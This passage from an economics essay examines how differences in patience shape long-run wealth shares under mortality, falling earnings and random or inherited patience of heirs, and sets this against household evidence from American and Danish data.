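People can also accumulate wealth at different rates because they choose different investments. *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2010) has two types of people with the same discount rate, but they differ in how much they dislike risk and in how willing they are to shift consumption over time. Bolder people hold more shares, so their wealth rises faster on average when the stock market does well. Earlier finance research had mostly studied such differences among people who live forever, and in those models one type generally ends up with all the wealth.

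Gârleanu and Panageas used Blanchard's constant risk of death and gave every newcomer the same earnings and no financial wealth, whatever their type. They then calculated the drift of one type's share of consumption, meaning its average rate of change. If type A's share is close to 0, the drift approaches

+ p × (A's fraction of newcomers) × (a new A's consumption relative to the average)

If its share is close to 1, the drift approaches

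− p × (B's fraction of newcomers) × (a new B's consumption relative to the average)

Random movements in the share also shrink to zero as the share approaches 0 or 1. The share can therefore fluctuate with the stock market, but whenever a type has almost vanished, newcomers of that type raise its share again. Without newcomers, p is 0 in both expressions and this effect disappears.

The same arithmetic explains the 67 percent in the first row of the table. The impatient type accounts for 33 percent of consumption and loses about 4 percent of that share each year, 2 percent because members die and 2 percent because survivors cut their spending. This loss is about 1.3 percent of the economy's consumption. The impatient newcomers who arrive each year make up 1 percent of the population and spend 1.3 times the average, so their consumption replaces the loss.

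Gârleanu and Panageas found that if the types differ in their willingness to shift consumption over time but are equally averse to risk, each type keeps a constant share between 0 and 1 in the steady state. This is the closest of their cases to a difference in patience, because one type again plans for faster consumption growth than the other at most interest rates.

For their numerical examples, they set the birth and death rates at 2 percent a year. They based this on the American birth rate plus immigration, which measures how quickly new people enter the economy. Using the death rate, which is about 0.8 percentage points lower, gave similar results. Their choice of number suggests that the arrival of newcomers matters more than death, but the model can't show this because its two rates are equal. They also made the bolder type a tenth of each cohort and chose attitudes to risk that would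 give its members two to three times the average consumption of everyone else, so that the group would account for 18 to 25 percent of all consumption. A difference in preferences can therefore make a group permanently richer without its share growing to nearly all consumption.

### Earnings that fall with age

People in Blanchard's basic economy are perpetually young, in that their risk of death does not rise and their earnings do not fall as they age. Blanchard himself relaxed the assumption about earnings. A sudden retirement would have complicated the mathematics, so he let each person's earnings fall at a constant rate throughout life while the economy's total wages stayed the same.

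Young people then earn more than the average wage and expect to earn much less later, so even impatient people have a reason to save, or at least borrow less. Blanchard found that this raises the capital stock and lowers the interest rate. A risk of death on its own has the opposite effect because it makes people spend faster, so the two together could raise or lower both the capital stock and the interest rate. If earnings fall fast enough, the interest rate can become negative, and the economy would be better off with less capital.

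Falling earnings can be added to the two-type economy with a death rate of 2 percent and free borrowing.

| Yearly fall in earnings | Interest rate | Patient type's share of consumption | Patient type's assets, as a multiple of the capital stock | Pareto exponent of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.03% | 67% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.52% | 60% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 2% | 1.03% | 56% | 1.2 | about 70 |

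If earnings fall by 2 percent a year, a newcomer earns twice the average wage, and her earnings halve every 35 years. The interest rate is barely above the patient type's discount rate, so a patient person's total wealth hardly grows, however long she lives, and the large fortunes disappear. If earnings fell by 3 percent a year, the interest rate would drop to about 0.6 percent, and even patient people would let their total wealth shrink with age, though they would still get about 53 percent of consumption.

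The perpetual-youth economy therefore exaggerates what people can achieve through patience when they earn mostly in the first part of their lives. Saving for old age makes capital more plentiful, which lowers the return on saving. The effect remains when earnings rise before they fall, as they do in practice. Gârleanu and Panageas used an estimated American earnings profile with a single type of person and found that the interest rate was generally lower than if people lived for ever.

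Blanchard also compared his model with estimates by the economist Fumio Hayashi of how consumption responds to wealth. Those estimates imply that people discount future wages at an annual rate 10 percentage points above the interest rate. If the risk of death explained all of that gap, the death rate would be 10 percent a year and expected life would be ten years. People live longer than that, so something else must account for most of the gap. Falling earnings could explain some of it, because they affect the value of the whole population's future wages in the same way as a higher death rate.

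### A risk of death that rises with age

Blanchard knew that a constant death rate was unrealistic. He noted that the risk of death is low and roughly constant between the ages of 20 and 40, and quoted estimates of 1 percent a year at 50, 3 percent at 60, 16 percent at 80 and 67 percent at 100. After about 40, the risk grows exponentially with age, a pattern known as Gompertz's law.

The difference becomes large over a few decades. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky 2011) gives the example of a 65-year-old whose risk of dying within the year is 0.8 percent and doubles about every six and a half years. She has a 5 percent chance of reaching 100, compared with 75 percent if her risk stayed at 0.8 percent.

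Heijdra and Romp found the same problem when they fitted a constant death rate to projected survival rates for Americans born in 2001. The best-fitting rate, 0.7 percent a year, implies too many deaths before the age of about 80 and leaves almost half of the population alive at 100. A model in which the death rate stays constant until about 61 and then rises linearly fit far better, and Gompertz's law with a constant added fit better still.

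Faruqee (2003), in *Debt, Deficits, and Age-specific Mortality*, had already replaced perpetual youth with "fleeting" youth. The death rate in his model depends on age and closely follows the real pattern, with Blanchard's constant rate as a special case. Heijdra and Romp objected that he had confused the yearly risk of death with the fraction of a cohort that has already died. He required the yearly risk to approach 100 percent as a cohort ages, but only the fraction who have died must do so. The mistake affects his formulas but not the case for letting mortality rise with age.

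Heijdra and Romp correctly worked out what happens when the risk of death rises with age. Some of Blanchard's results still hold. A fair annuity pays each person a premium equal to her current risk of death, so an 80-year-old with a 16 percent risk earns 16 percent on top of the interest rate. She also discounts the coming year by an extra 16 percent. The two still cancel, so a survivor's consumption grows at r − ρ at every age, whatever the pattern of mortality.

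The fraction of wealth that people spend now rises with age, as it does for savers who know when they will die, instead of staying constant at ρ + p. Human wealth falls with age, even with a constant wage, because old people can expect fewer remaining years of wages. Financial assets again rise and then fall, whereas under a constant death rate they keep rising until death. Very old people have few assets left, but their annuities pay so much that they can still spend a lot.

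Real mortality therefore eliminates the centuries-old fortunes in the Pareto tail. At an interest rate of 2.03 percent, a patient person who has been an adult for 80 years spends only 2.3 times as much as a newcomer. By then her total wealth is smaller than a newcomer's, because it has to last only a few more years. To spend ten times as much as a newcomer, she would need to live about another 140 years. Nobody lives that long, but a constant 2 percent risk of death would put about 1 percent of patient people above that level.

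The effect on the patient type's share of consumption is smaller. In the table of long lives above, everyone dies at the same age. If they instead face a constant risk of death, with the same average lifespan, this share changes as follows.

| Expected adult life | Everyone dies at the same age | Constant risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 55% | 64% |
| 150 years | 70% | 76% |
| 300 years | 83% | 85% |
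| 1,000 years | 94% | 94% |

The patient type holds a larger share of wealth under a constant risk of death than under a fixed date of death, because some people live much longer than average. With an expected adult life of 60 years, about 14 percent of people live 120 years as adults, and by then the patient own far more than the impatient. Real lifespans vary more than under a fixed date but much less than under a constant risk, so for human lives the patient type's share probably lies between 55 and 64 percent in this simple economy. For lives of several centuries, the pattern of mortality makes little difference to the share.

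Robert Barro suggested to Blanchard an interpretation that makes a constant risk easier to believe. The agent could be a family, and p could be the chance each year that the family dies out or that its current members stop caring about their heirs. A family can last for centuries without growing old, so the large fortunes in the tail become possible again. But p would then depend on how families treat their heirs and could be much lower than any person's risk of death.

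## Heirs: what happens when wealth passes down

Whether death limits a patient owner depends on who gets the estate. It may leave the family, as when an annuity company takes it, or pass to an heir. If heirs always share their parents' patience, the patient families' share of the economy approaches 100 percent, as if nobody died. If each heir's patience is random, the patient as a group keep a stable share of wealth, though the gaps between individual families may keep widening. The same holds for any owner with successors, including an AI system that a newer model replaces.

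### A family that acts like one immortal person

In 1974 Robert Barro added parents' concern for their children to the overlapping-generations model. Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, describe his assumption: the well-being of each generation depends on its own consumption and on the well-being of the next generation. With log utility, the well-being of generation t can be written as

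Uₜ = log cₜ + β Uₜ₊₁

where β is the weight that parents give to their children's well-being. The children's well-being depends on the grandchildren's in the same way, so Uₜ₊₁ = log cₜ₊₁ + β Uₜ₊₂. Repeating the substitution gives

Uₜ = log cₜ + β log cₜ₊₁ + β² log cₜ₊₂ + …

A parent who cares directly only about her own children therefore gives some weight to every later generation. An immortal person with a discount factor of β would give the same weights to her own future. The parent's children will also want to carry out her plan, because they weigh the generations after them in the same way. So the family saves like one immortal person, even though all its members die. Becker's theorem then applies to families, and the most patient family ends up with all the capital.

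The argument works only if parents and children give each other money. An impatient parent might prefer to leave her children debts. If the law doesn't allow this, she leaves nothing, and her children live only on their wages, like the impatient households in Becker's economy.

Parents may also care about their heirs less than they care about themselves. Suppose a person gives her heir's well-being a fraction a of the weight that she would give her own at the same date, and each heir does the same. At a constant death rate p, the average weight on a year that is t years away is then

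e^(−(ρ + p(1 − a))t)

People who don't care about their heirs (a = 0) discount at ρ + p, as in Yaari's model, while those who care about their heirs as much as themselves (a = 1) discount at ρ, as in Barro's. If the death rate is 2 percent and everyone cares half as much about their heirs as about themselves, a patient person discounts at 2 percent instead of 1, and an impatient person at 5 percent instead of 4. Patient families' wealth therefore still grows 3 percentage points a year faster than impatient families'. As long as heirs resemble their parents and both types care equally about them, weaker concern for descendants doesn't slow the rise of patient families relative to impatient ones.

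Bernheim and Bagwell objected that real families are not separate lines of descent, because every child has two parents from different families. Suppose Ann's daughter is married to Bob's son, and Ann and Bob each give their own child £20. If the government takes £5 from Ann and gives it to Bob, Ann can give £5 less and Bob £5 more. The couple still get £40, and nobody's consumption changes. Enough marriages would link almost everyone in this way. Bernheim and Bagwell showed that no tax or transfer would then have any real effect, even between strangers, and that prices would play no part in allocating goods. Since taxes and prices do matter, they concluded that the world is not even approximately made up of Barro's families.

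Their argument is strong against the assumption that nearly all families behave like this. It doesn't rule out that a few do, and a single patient family that kept its fortune together for centuries would be enough to matter here. But that family's children would also marry, and their spouses might be less patient.

### When each heir's patience is a matter of chance

In a hypothetical economy, all income comes from capital. Half of the people are patient, with a discount rate of 1 percent, and half are impatient, with a rate of 4 percent. Each year, everyone spends a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate. Two percent of the people die each year, and each leaves everything to one heir, who is equally likely to be patient or impatient.

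With log utility, someone who cares fully about her descendants will spend a fraction ρ of her wealth even if she expects her heir to be a spendthrift. If she leaves 1 percent more, every later holder can consume 1 percent more, whatever fraction they spend. So her reward for saving is the same as if they shared her patience.

Write s for the patient type's share of all wealth. Because patient people's wealth grows 3 percentage points faster, saving raises s by 0.03 × s(1 − s) a year. Deaths take 2 percent of the patient type's wealth each year, while patient heirs receive half of everything that the dead leave behind. Together:

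yearly change in s = 0.03 × s(1 − s) − 0.02 × (s − ½)

The two terms cancel when s is (1 + √13)/6, or about 77 percent. If every heir were as patient as the parent, the second term would disappear and s would tend to 100 percent.

| Year | Patient type's share of wealth if heirs' patience is random | If heirs are as patient as their parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 71% | 82% |
| 100 | 76% | 95% |
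| 150 | 77% | 99% |

For the first few decades, the columns are fairly close because most of the original owners are still alive or died recently. After about a century, random inheritance has almost stopped the patient type's rise.

The patient type owns 77 percent of the wealth but accounts for only 45 percent of consumption, because it spends its wealth at a quarter of the other type's rate. Its share of wealth also depends on how often wealth changes hands. That share would settle at 67 percent if holders lasted 25 years on average instead of 50, and at 98 percent if they lasted 1,000 years.

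Suppose instead that the government took all estates and divided them equally among newcomers. Half of the newcomers would be patient, so patient people would again receive half of what the dead left behind, and their share of wealth would again settle at 77 percent. If people cared nothing for these newcomers, both types would spend an extra 2 percent of their wealth each year, leaving the share unchanged. The patient type's share is limited because the next holder may not be patient, whether or not that holder is a relative.

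### Random heirs in an economy with wages

Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, built a fuller model on this idea. A fixed fraction of people die each period, and each heir inherits the whole fortune but draws a new discount factor from an unchanging distribution. People choose how much to work and how much to save. They do not care about their heirs and cannot buy annuities, so they leave behind whatever they own when they die.

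People therefore accumulate wealth only if the interest rate, after depreciation, is higher than about ρ + p. Those patient enough to accumulate will, if they live long enough, stop working and live on their investments while these continue to grow. Impatient people who live long enough will spend their inheritance and then live on their wages.

Andolfatto and Redekop proved that, for any given wage and interest rate, wealth settles into the same stable distribution however unequal it was at the start. They assumed only that some heirs are patient enough to accumulate and others are not. A long enough run of patient heirs can lift a family from nothing to above any middling level of wealth, and a long enough run of impatient ones can bring the richest family below it. Every family has some chance of either, so its original fortune eventually stops affecting how rich its heirs are likely to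 be.

Their proof also caps the capital each person can hold. They imposed the cap for technical reasons and argued that the accumulators' finite lifespan is what really stops them. But the proof also relies on the cap to rule out fortunes that keep growing from one generation to the next. It is therefore better evidence that random heirs limit the patient type than that they limit the largest fortunes.

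Andolfatto and Redekop believed that they could match any distribution of wealth by choosing a suitable distribution of patience, so a good fit to the real economy wouldn't confirm that patience is the cause. But their computations consistently showed that when the population as a whole is more patient, wages are higher and the return on capital is lower. The poorest and least patient people gain the most because they live on wages.

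They also claimed that a lower death rate has exactly the same effect as greater patience. This is true for one person's saving plans, which depend only on the discount factor multiplied by the chance of survival. But with a lower death rate, fortunes also pass less often to heirs, whose patience is random. In the simpler economy above, this alone raised the patient type's share of wealth from 77 to 98 percent when lives became twenty times as long.

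In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used changing patience to explain how unequal American wealth is. In their model, families live forever, face spells of unemployment and have one of three discount rates, equivalent to about 2.8, 4.4 and 5.9 percent a year. At any time, 80 percent of families have the middle rate and 10 percent have each of the others. A family keeps the highest or lowest rate for 50 years on average, then returns to the middle one, roughly as if a new generation had taken over.

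When every family in Krusell and Smith's model had the same discount rate, the richest 1 percent owned 3 percent of the wealth. With three rates they owned 24 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the American data the paper used. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything), rose from 0.25 to 0.82, close to the 0.79 in the data. Fairly small differences in patience can therefore produce very unequal wealth within a few generations, even if those differences don't last. But Krusell and Smith chose the three rates with the wealth data in mind, so the close match doesn't establish that people's patience differs by this much.

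### Why single families can still drift apart

In the example, patient people as a group hold a steady 77 percent of wealth, but the members of that group keep changing. If all income comes from capital, the wealth of an individual lineage is not stable in this way. The interest rate in that economy is 1.7 percent when total wealth is constant. A lineage's fortune then grows by 0.7 percent a year under a patient holder and shrinks by 2.3 percent a year under an impatient one. Each lineage has a patient holder about half of the time, so the typical fortune shrinks by 0.8 percent a year. Average wealth still stays the same because a few lineages have long runs of patient holders and become extremely rich.

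No mechanism narrows the gaps between these fortunes. If all lineages start with equal wealth, after 500 years a lineage richer than five-sixths of the others has roughly 600 times as much as one poorer than five-sixths of them. After 1,000 years the ratio is roughly 10,000.

In a finite population, a few lineages would eventually own nearly everything. With a million lineages, this would take about 3,000 years. The patient type's share would then depend on whether the heads of the leading families happened to be patient, rather than staying near 77 percent. So random inheritance stops the patient from taking over as a class, but without some other source of income it doesn't stop wealth from concentrating in a few families.

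Dividing all estates equally among newcomers would prevent this, because every fortune would be broken up when its owner died. Wages also help, since in Andolfatto and Redekop's economy an heir who inherits nothing can still work and, if she is patient, rebuild the family's fortune.

Benhabib and Bisin (2007), in *The distribution of wealth*, studied a case in which the government provides the starting money. They used Blanchard's constant risk of death, assumed that some people want to leave bequests and, for most of the analysis, ignored earnings. The government taxes capital income and estates and gives the proceeds to the young poor. Wealth then settles into a Pareto distribution, which is less concentrated when more people receive these payments. Benhabib and Bisin considered both this redistribution and the growth of fortunes over time and through inheritance critical to the result.

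The largest fortunes can still be large even with a minimum at the bottom of the distribution. When Benhabib and Bisin added earnings to the model, inheritance still determined the shape of the distribution among the very rich. In a tentative calibration, inherited wealth accounted for just under a third of American wealth inequality in 1992.

### How closely heirs resemble their parents

Real heirs probably resemble their parents in patience, but only partly. Suppose that in the all-capital economy a given fraction of heirs are exactly as patient as their parents, and the rest are equally likely to be of either type. That fraction is then the correlation between the patience of parents and heirs.

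| Correlation between parent and heir | Patient type's share of wealth | Patient type's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 88% |
| 1 | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

A moderate correlation between parents' and children's patience raises the patient type's share of consumption only moderately. For that share to reach 90 percent, the correlation would have to be above 0.9. Even a small chance that an heir is impatient has a large effect over the centuries, because it recurs every time the fortune passes to a new heir.

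Marriage alone could keep the correlation well below that. Suppose every child is exactly as patient as one of her parents, chosen at random, and people marry without regard to patience. The heir to a patient person's money then takes after the spouse half the time. This gives the same result as a correlation of 0.5, so the patient type would own 86 percent of the wealth. If patient people tended to marry each other, that share would be higher.

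Studies find that patience runs in families. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) describes the transmission as strong in both Danish families, studied by Brenøe and Epper, and Bangladeshi families, studied by Chowdhury and colleagues. Dohmen and colleagues found that children's attitudes to risk and trust also resemble their parents'. The cause could be genes, imitation or upbringing.

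The patient type's long-run share depends heavily on whether "strong" means a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. It also depends on whether the children of unusually patient parents tend to be closer to the average. According to Stefanski and Trew, neither the Danish nor the Bangladeshi study found this tendency, but they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. A correlation between parents and children is also not enough to determine how much of a founder's patience remains after five or six generations.

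### Patient families may also have more children

Stefanski and Trew argue that patient people have become a larger share of the population because they have more children and pass their patience on. They use this to explain why the world's real interest rate fell from 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today.

In their model, parents divide their income between their own consumption, raising children and buying land. They care about how many children they have and how well off those children will be. Raising children is partly a way of providing for the future, like saving, so more patient parents have more of them. Each child is exactly as patient as the parent. From one generation of 25 years to the next, the relative size of two dynasties changes in proportion to their discount factors:

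(Nᵢ/Nⱼ) next generation = (βᵢ/βⱼ) × (Nᵢ/Nⱼ) this generation

N is the number of people in a dynasty and β is its discount factor over 25 years. Total consumption follows the same rule, so the most patient dynasty's share of both tends to 100 percent.

Stefanski and Trew fitted the model to modern surveys and experiments on patience, then worked backwards to estimate how patient people were in 1300. The interest rate in the model fell by about 9 percentage points between 1300 and 2000, compared with an average decline of nearly 11 points in the data. In a version where everyone was equally patient, it fell by less than 2 points. The growing share of patient people explained from about half of the decline to more than all of it, depending on the version of the model and how they measured the decline.

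The most patient dynasty in this model comes to dominate because its population grows faster than the others'. Its total consumption grows at the same rate as its population relative to any other dynasty's, so its members never become richer compared with other people than they were at the start. When it accounts for nearly all consumption, it also contains nearly all the people. In an earlier version of the paper, Stefanski and Trew (2020) found that wealth inequality falls as the population becomes more alike. The process takes thousands of years to finish.

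The model requires patience to have a large effect on family size. If one dynasty's yearly discount rate is 1 percentage point lower than another's, its numbers grow about 28 percent more each generation. Some evidence links patience to larger families. German adults who rate themselves as more patient on a scale from 0 to 10 tend to have more children, even after Stefanski and Trew control for age, income and other characteristics. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children, though wealth could have caused this without patience. Neither finding establishes that the effect is as large as the model requires, or that it has lasted seven centuries.

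Stefanski and Trew also considered what happens if children don't copy their parents exactly. In one experiment, 1 percent of the people in the dynasty with the median level of patience became more or less patient and passed the change on to all their descendants. Those who became less patient soon dwindled and had little effect on the economy. Those who rose to the highest level of patience quickly bought up all the capital and dominated the population in less than a thousand years, instead of several thousand. Stefanski and Trew concluded that imperfect inheritance would probably speed up the rise of the patient.

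This result doesn't contradict the 77 percent result, because the two rest on different assumptions. In the experiment that produced the 77 percent figure, the change happens once and every later generation inherits it. In the all-capital economy, any new heir might be impatient, even in a family that has been patient for centuries.

The outcome then depends on whom heirs resemble when they don't resemble their parents. Suppose half of all children copy their parents' patience, and patient people have a yearly birth rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for impatient people. If the other half take after a random member of the current population, patient people rise from half of the population to 73 percent after 200 years, 92 percent after 500, and eventually nearly everyone. If the other half are always equally likely to be patient or impatient, patient people never exceed about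 61 percent. Larger families can therefore help patient people take over completely if children learn patience from those around them, but not if a fixed share of the other half are impatient by nature.

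## How much patience explains in household data

Patience explains a noticeable but limited part of wealth inequality in household data. *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?* (Hendricks 2005) estimates that differences in discount rates add between 3 and 13 percentage points to the share of American wealth that the richest 1 percent own. In a Danish experiment, the most patient third of people ranked only 6 or 7 percentiles above the least patient third in wealth. This fits models of mortal savers, in which patient people are richer than others but don't end up with everything. But the studies observe people for part of one lifetime, so they are much weaker evidence of what patience could do over many generations.

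### What wealth near retirement reveals

A household may have little saved because it is impatient or because it has been unlucky. Hendricks separated these explanations by looking at how wealth inequality changes with age. Young households' wealth depends mostly on their pay so far and how much they set aside for emergencies. By retirement, households with the same discount rate and the same lifetime earnings should own roughly the same amount. If households with the same lifetime earnings retire with very different wealth, they probably differed in how willing they were to save.

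He used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, which recorded their wealth in 1984, 1989, 1994 and 1999. He grouped households by year of birth to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. The Gini coefficient of wealth within cohorts fell from 0.87 at age 25 to 0.65 at age 60.

Hendricks then built a model economy in which people start work at 22, retire at 64 and die by 90. Their pay is subject to nearly permanent shocks, and they can't borrow. When he gave everyone the same discount factor, the model had too much inequality among the young and too little from middle age onwards. He therefore gave people one of seven discount factors between 0.90 and 1.02, and searched for the mix that best reproduced the American pattern of inequality by age. The effect on overall inequality depended on what happened to estates.

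| What happens to estates | Gini, equal patience | Gini, different patience | Richest 1%'s share, equal patience | Richest 1%'s share, different patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes them | 0.70 | 0.77 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Parents leave them by accident | 0.69 | 0.74 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Parents leave them on purpose | 0.70 | 0.82 | 9.4% | 22.6% |

In the survey, the Gini coefficient was 0.75 and the richest 1 percent owned 24.4 percent of the wealth. So if people save only for themselves, even large differences in patience explain only a small part of the largest fortunes. In the first version, a quarter of households had a discount rate of about 11 percent, while 12 percent of households valued next year's well-being more than this year's.

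The third version needed much less variation. In it, parents care as much about their children as about themselves, and half of all children inherit their parents' patience. About 81 percent of households had a discount rate of roughly 7 percent, and only 6.5 percent had one below the 4 percent interest rate. A small minority of families who save patiently and leave estates on purpose can therefore account for most of the wealth at the top.

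These effects are far smaller than those Krusell and Smith found in a model where families live forever. When Hendricks put their small spread of discount factors into his own model, the Gini coefficient rose by less than 0.01. After he removed retirement and most of the uncertainty about pay from the version with deliberate bequests, the same spread raised it from 0.38 to 0.61.

The reason is that everyone in his full model, patient or not, saves for old age and against bad luck. This saving supplies so much capital that the interest rate is below even the more patient households' discount rates, so they build up a reserve of a certain size and then stop. Without those other reasons to save, the interest rate is close to the average discount rate, so a slightly more patient household has a discount rate below the interest rate and keeps accumulating. Retirement and risky pay, along with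 death, therefore limit how much patient households accumulate in this model.

Hendricks also checked the correlation between lifetime earnings and wealth at retirement, which he had not used to choose the discount factors. It is about 0.5 in the American data. In the model, it was above 0.9 when everyone was equally patient, about 0.7 when patience varied, and 0.49 when patience varied and parents left deliberate bequests. This is good evidence that people with similar earnings differ in something that makes them save different amounts. Low earners in the model still had far too little wealth, because they relied almost entirely on their state pensions.

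Hendricks's survey doesn't sample enough rich people, and he regarded his model as a description of the bottom 99 percent. A single family with an enormous fortune could be missing from the data.

### A small spread of discount rates can also fit

In *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017) needed a much smaller spread. Their main model uses Blanchard's constant risk of death, about 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average working life of 40 years. Pay varies at random through both temporary and permanent shocks.

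When all households are equally patient, the richest 1 percent in this model own about 10 percent of the wealth. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, the American survey the paper used, the richest 1 percent own about a third and the poorest 60 percent own only 2 or 3 percent. Carroll and colleagues then varied the discount factor to fit the survey. They found that quarterly factors between roughly 0.98 and 0.99, or annual discount rates of about 8 to 4 percent, matched the wealth distribution "remarkably well".

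A close fit is weak evidence about patience, because the modellers chose the spread of discount factors to produce it. They also describe the discount factor as a stand-in for other differences between households, including age, optimism, attitudes to risk and returns on savings. Someone who expects her pay to rise quickly may save as little as someone who is impatient, and a model fitted to wealth alone can't distinguish the two.

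Carroll and colleagues did test the model on another measure, the share of an unexpected one-off payment that people spend within a year. In standard models, households spend about 4 percent of it. In the model with varied patience they spend about 20 percent, which is at the low end of the 20 to 60 percent range taken from earlier studies. Households in the poorer half spend up to 50 percent because they have so little saved. This supports the idea that many households aim to hold little wealth, though their reason could be something other than impatience.

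Death has a second role in this model. Permanent shocks to pay accumulate over a lifetime, so the incomes of people who never died would drift further and further apart. Death counteracts this by replacing people with newcomers on average pay. An earlier paper by three of the same economists showed that the distribution of wealth is stable if the chance of surviving a quarter, multiplied by the average squared shock to pay, is below 1. Here the product is

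0.99375 × 1.0036 = 0.997

It would exceed 1 if working lives lasted more than about 69 years on average. With much longer lives, luck alone might therefore keep widening the distribution, even if everyone were equally patient.

It isn't clear why Hendricks's model and that of Carroll and colleagues need such different spreads of discount factors. Carroll and colleagues report that a small spread works about as well when households have realistic life cycles, so the very long lives that a constant death rate allows don't seem to explain the difference, although they do make large fortunes easier to produce. Hendricks also fitted a different pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the richest 1 percent still owned only 13 to 15 percent of wealth when he chose discount factors to match the wealth distribution directly. The spread a model needs evidently depends on its other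 assumptions, which is a good reason to measure patience separately.

### Measured patience and Danish wealth records

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues measured people's patience in Denmark and compared it with their wealth. In 2015 they invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven to take part in an online experiment with real payments. About 13 percent, or 3,620 people, completed it. Epper and colleagues linked each participant's answers to administrative records of that person's wealth, which rely on reports from banks and other institutions.

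Each participant had ten blocks of money, each worth about $4, that she could receive in eight weeks. She could postpone any number of them for another eight weeks to earn interest. She made this choice at five interest rates, between 5 and 25 percent for the eight weeks, and her patience score was the average fraction of blocks she postponed. None of the money was available immediately, so the score doesn't depend on a special temptation to take money today.

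Epper and colleagues divided the participants into three equal groups by score and compared their wealth ranks among people born in the same year. Between 2001 and 2015, the most patient group always ranked about 6 or 7 percentiles above the least patient. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same, while people whose parents were in the richest third ranked about 15 percentiles above those whose parents were in the poorest.

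Patient people could be richer for reasons other than saving. Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables, including education, school grades, income, parental wealth and attitudes to risk. About three-quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. It was close to zero among the poorest people and small among those who had little money readily available, as one would expect if impatient people had already run down their savings and couldn't borrow more. At the 95th percentile of wealth, the association was about three times the average.

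Wealth might also make people patient, since wealthy people can more easily wait for a payment. To test this, Epper and colleagues used a survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955, who had answered a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Their answers predicted their wealth rank about 30 years later. Wealth in middle age is therefore unlikely to explain the whole association, though family background could have affected both patience and wealth.

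#### How large the gap is

On average, the most patient third had DKK 215,000 (about $33,000) more wealth than the least patient third. Judging from the published percentiles, average wealth in the sample was probably around DKK 700,000. On that rough estimate, the most patient third owned about 38 percent of the sample's wealth and the least patient third about 28 percent.

This is a small gap compared with the one that the simple life-cycle theory predicts for discount rates of 1 and 4 percent. Epper and colleagues derive a formula for wealth at each age. With log utility, a person who has been an adult for u years and will be one for T years in total has

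wealth = Y × e^(ru) × (fraction received − fraction spent)

Y is the present value of everything she will receive in her life, and the two fractions are the parts of it that she has received and spent so far. Only the second depends on her patience:

fraction spent = (1 − e^(−ρu))/(1 − e^(−ρT))

In the earlier example, people work from 20 to 60 at constant pay and die at 80, and the interest rate is 3 percent. By 37, the average age of the Danish participants, a patient person has spent 35 percent of her lifetime resources and owns about 8.7 years' pay, while an impatient person has spent 54 percent and owns about 1.1 years' pay. The gap among the Danish participants was only a little over half a year's gross income. In the example, a difference in discount rates of about 0.2 percentage points would produce a gap that size.

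The true differences are probably larger. Five choices about small sums measure patience imprecisely, so each third must include many people who belong in another, and this shrinks the gap. Limits on borrowing shrink it too. The experiment can't provide a better figure for the discount rates themselves. Taken literally, the answers imply average rates of 39 to 51 percent a year, and hardly anyone with such a rate would save for retirement at 3 percent interest. People seem to treat the choices in an experiment separately from the rest of their finances, so the scores are more useful for ranking people than for estimating ρ.

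### Patience, schooling and earnings

Patience could also make people rich through their careers. Studying means giving up pay now for higher pay later, so patient people have more reason to do it. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, built a model to measure how much this adds to wealth inequality. The people in the model differ only in their discount rates, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 percent. Suen took this range from Emily Lawrance's estimates for the top and bottom 5 percent of American households by income.

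Suen's agents live for ever, so he needed another way to stop the most patient from owning all the capital. He assumed that people enjoy owning wealth for its own sake. In a simple version with log utility and no growth, each person's wealth settles at the level where

ρ − r = v × consumption/wealth

Here v measures how much people value owning wealth. Even an impatient person keeps some wealth, because she values an extra pound of it more when she has less. At an interest rate of 0.7 percent, someone with a discount rate of 0.8 percent would own 28 times as much wealth relative to her consumption as someone with a rate of 3.5 percent. As v falls towards zero, the economy approaches Becker's and the most patient group's share of the capital approaches 100 percent.

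In the full model, people also divide their time between work and training. Patient people train more and earn more, which brings income inequality close to the American level. But when Suen removed training, the Gini coefficient of wealth fell by only 1.5 percent, so nearly all the wealth inequality in his model comes from saving.

This result may not hold when lifetimes are finite. In Suen's economy, patient people have unlimited time to build up more savings than impatient people, whereas higher pay makes a difference within a few years. Suen also chose v so that the model would match the American Gini coefficient for wealth.

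The Danish results are better evidence against the view that patience works mainly through schooling and earnings. If it did, most of the association should have disappeared once Epper and colleagues controlled for education, grades and income. Their estimates may still understate the role of schooling, because the participants were in their thirties or early forties. People who study for longer start earning later and their pay then rises more steeply, so much of the extra wealth from their education would come after the ages the study covered.

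Wider evidence also links patience to earnings. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between imaginary payments today and in a year. Within countries, patient people had more education, were more likely to save and had higher incomes. But the differences in income were small, and a one standard deviation increase in patience was associated with about 5 percent more income.

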